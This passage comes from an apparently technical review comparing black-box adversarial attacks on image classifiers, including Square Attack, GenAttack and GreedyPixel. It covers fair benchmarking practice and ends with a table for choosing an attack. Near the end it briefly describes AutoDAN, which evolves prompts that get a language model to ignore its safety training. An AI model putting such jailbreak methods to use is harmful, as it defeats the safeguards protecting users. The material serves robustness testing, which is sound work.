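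Square Attack improves a single candidate, which starts as the image with vertical stripes of +ε and −ε added. At each step, the attack picks a square at random, sets the perturbation of each colour channel in it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change only if the score improves.

In tests by Javeri and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded on 99.5% of images against an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, using an average of 134 queries, and on 97.9% against a vision transformer. Both tests used an ε of 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries. These attacks were untargeted, so the 134-query average can't be compared with the 11,081 queries for GenAttack's targeted attacks.

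Lapid and colleagues' matched test is more useful for judging evolutionary search. QuEry Attack needed about as many queries as Square Attack on ImageNet, which leaves little reason to prefer the more complicated method for untargeted attacks. The test doesn't show how GenAttack would compare on targeted ones.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) review 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in *SoK*. They call efficient random search, with Square Attack among the leading examples, the state of the art for perturbations within a fixed bound, and they list genetic algorithms among the classical techniques. They also report nearly perfect success within 10,000 queries when all scores are available, apparently for targeted attacks. GenAttack succeeds on a little under half of ImageNet images within the same query limit. By their account, gradient estimation tends to do better when the goal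 is the smallest possible perturbation.

Bayesian optimization is another option when very few queries are allowed. It models the scores seen so far to choose each new query. However, in the review's test with full scores, Square Attack needed fewer queries and less running time.

### What a fair test needs

Suya and colleagues mainly criticize researchers for comparing attacks that have different information. In one published comparison, an attack called ODS-RGF used four other models as stand-ins for the target and beat Square Attack, which had none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models in the simplest way they could. They first made adversarial examples for the stand-ins, submitted those to the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images for which those examples failed.

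| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack without stand-in models | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with stand-in models | 100% | 117 |

The original ranking reversed, with a tenfold difference in queries. The same check should apply to MGAAttack and other genetic attacks that start from perturbations made on another model. A fair comparison would give Square Attack the same start.

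The comparison also depends on which scores the service returns, and many commercial services return them for only the few most likely classes. In a targeted attack, the target class is usually missing from that list at first, so GenAttack cannot compute fitness. Ilyas and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from an image of the target class and gradually moving it towards the original, keeping the target among the returned classes. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in a similar way, but a label-only attack mostly did better. Anyone testing such a service should therefore include a label-only attack, even though some scores are available.

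The review also recommends harder tests, such as targeted attacks, small bounds and adversarially trained models. When nearly every attack succeeds, success rates can't show which is best. In one of the reviewers' tests, Square Attack's random noise fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of images with the first query, so any untargeted comparison should report the first-query success rate.

Running time matters little to someone who pays for each query, but it can matter more than the query count to someone testing their own model. GenAttack can score a whole generation in one batch, while Square Attack needs the scores from each change before it makes the next. This advantage mostly disappears when a tester attacks many images at once, because Square Attack can then fill the batch with different images.

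In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong and colleagues distinguish between comparing the results searches reach on a fixed budget and comparing the effort they need to reach a fixed result. They recommend independent repeated runs, summarized with medians, interquartile ranges and confidence intervals. For a genetic attack, running it on each image with several random seeds shows how much of the variation comes from chance in the search and how much from differences between images.

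A comparison should also account for how much tuning each attack received. If researchers try many mutation settings for their own attack but run competing attacks with default settings, some of the improvement will come from the extra tuning.

### GreedyPixel and the position in 2026

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) searches an image one pixel at a time, starting with the most influential pixels according to the gradient of a stand-in model. For each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colour channels and keeps the best one if it improves the score. This takes eight queries per pixel, so a budget of 20,000 queries covers 2,500 pixels, or 5% of a 224×224 image.

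In untargeted tests with an ε of 4/255 (0.016) and that budget, GreedyPixel succeeded on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 60.0% of images for a ResNet-50 and 37.8% for a vision transformer. With 100,000 queries, the ResNet-50 figure rose to 98.1%.

GreedyPixel's reported average for the ResNet-50 is 13,152 queries with a limit of 20,000, but this can't be compared with an average like Meunier and colleagues'. GreedyPixel's averages at different limits are consistent only if each failure is counted as using the full limit. If they covered only successes, the images that first succeeded between 50,000 and 100,000 queries would have needed about 44,000 on average, which is impossible. Excluding failures lowers the 13,152 to about 8,600.

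The stand-in model helped only a little. When the attack visited pixels in random order, success on the ResNet-50 fell from 60.0% to 54.9%. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the pixel-by-pixel search.

Wang and colleagues argue that GreedyPixel, which searches over single pixels, can find perturbations that a search over squares can't, which is true in principle but doesn't make it efficient. They didn't run Square Attack or a genetic attack as a black-box competitor. In Lapid and colleagues' test, Square Attack had a median of 248 queries on a ResNet-50, though with an ε 1.5 times as large. GreedyPixel's clearer strength is that its changes are hard to see. In a study with 30 participants, 49 of its 50 ImageNet examples passed as unaltered, compared with 43 of 50 for a competing attack.

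They also claim that after one pass through the image, no change to a single pixel can improve the score further. This is guaranteed only after a complete pass in which nothing changes, because changes to later pixels can make a different choice better for an earlier one.

GreedyPixel could still be useful as a check for gradient masking. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, its success rates were 16.4%, 14.0% and 21.3%, compared with 16.7%, 14.2% and 21.8% for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks with full access to the model. GreedyPixel never beat the attacks with full access by more than a negligible margin, so these results show no sign of masking.

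Genetic attacks have become uncommon in tests of new defences for image classifiers. Javeri and colleagues, for example, didn't use one. They used Bandits, which estimates gradients, and Square Attack, SignHunter and BruSLeAttack, which are different kinds of direct search. In 2026, Zarzecki and Arabas tested seven optimizers and ranked a genetic algorithm near the top, but they compared it only with other population-based methods and didn't include Square Attack or CMA-ES.

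Dong and colleagues' October 2026 survey treats GenAttack as one of the works that established evolutionary attacks, but its case for using them today rests largely on other kinds of input. One attack it describes alters malware while checking that the program still runs. Another, AutoDAN, swaps and rewrites parts of prompts to evolve ones that get a language model to ignore its safety training. Crossover and mutation can work on any input that can be cut up and recombined, including programs and sentences, where adding a little noise makes no sense. This is a good reason to consider a genetic algorithm, but it isn't evidence that one beats a simpler search with the same building blocks.

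### Choosing an attack

| What is being tested | Reasonable choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, all scores, untargeted | Square Attack | About as efficient as QuEry Attack on the same ImageNet images, and simpler |
| Image classifier, all scores, targeted | CMA-ES with tiles or the parsimonious attack, with GenAttack as a second check | Medians of 4,692 and 5,116 against 11,081, from separate tests |
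| Image classifier whose weights are available | A gradient attack, then a gradient-free one on the same images | Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack succeeded on all 100 images in Alzantot and colleagues' tests, with and without ensemble adversarial training |
| Image classifier that rounds its input | A genetic attack or another search with large enough steps | GenAttack succeeded on 95% of ImageNet images with bit-depth reduction and ZOO on 8% |
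| Keyword spotter that returns scores | A genetic attack | 87% of targeted attempts succeeded |
| Speech recognizer with scores for every frame | Gradient estimation | 19 successes in 30, against 3 for the hybrid genetic attack |
| Image classifier that returns only some scores | A label-only attack, alongside one adapted to partial scores | A label-only attack mostly beat the adapted Square Attack in Suya and colleagues' test |
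| Programs, prompts and other inputs made of separate parts | A genetic attack, compared with random changes of the same kind | Working examples in Dong and colleagues' survey, but no matched comparison of query counts |
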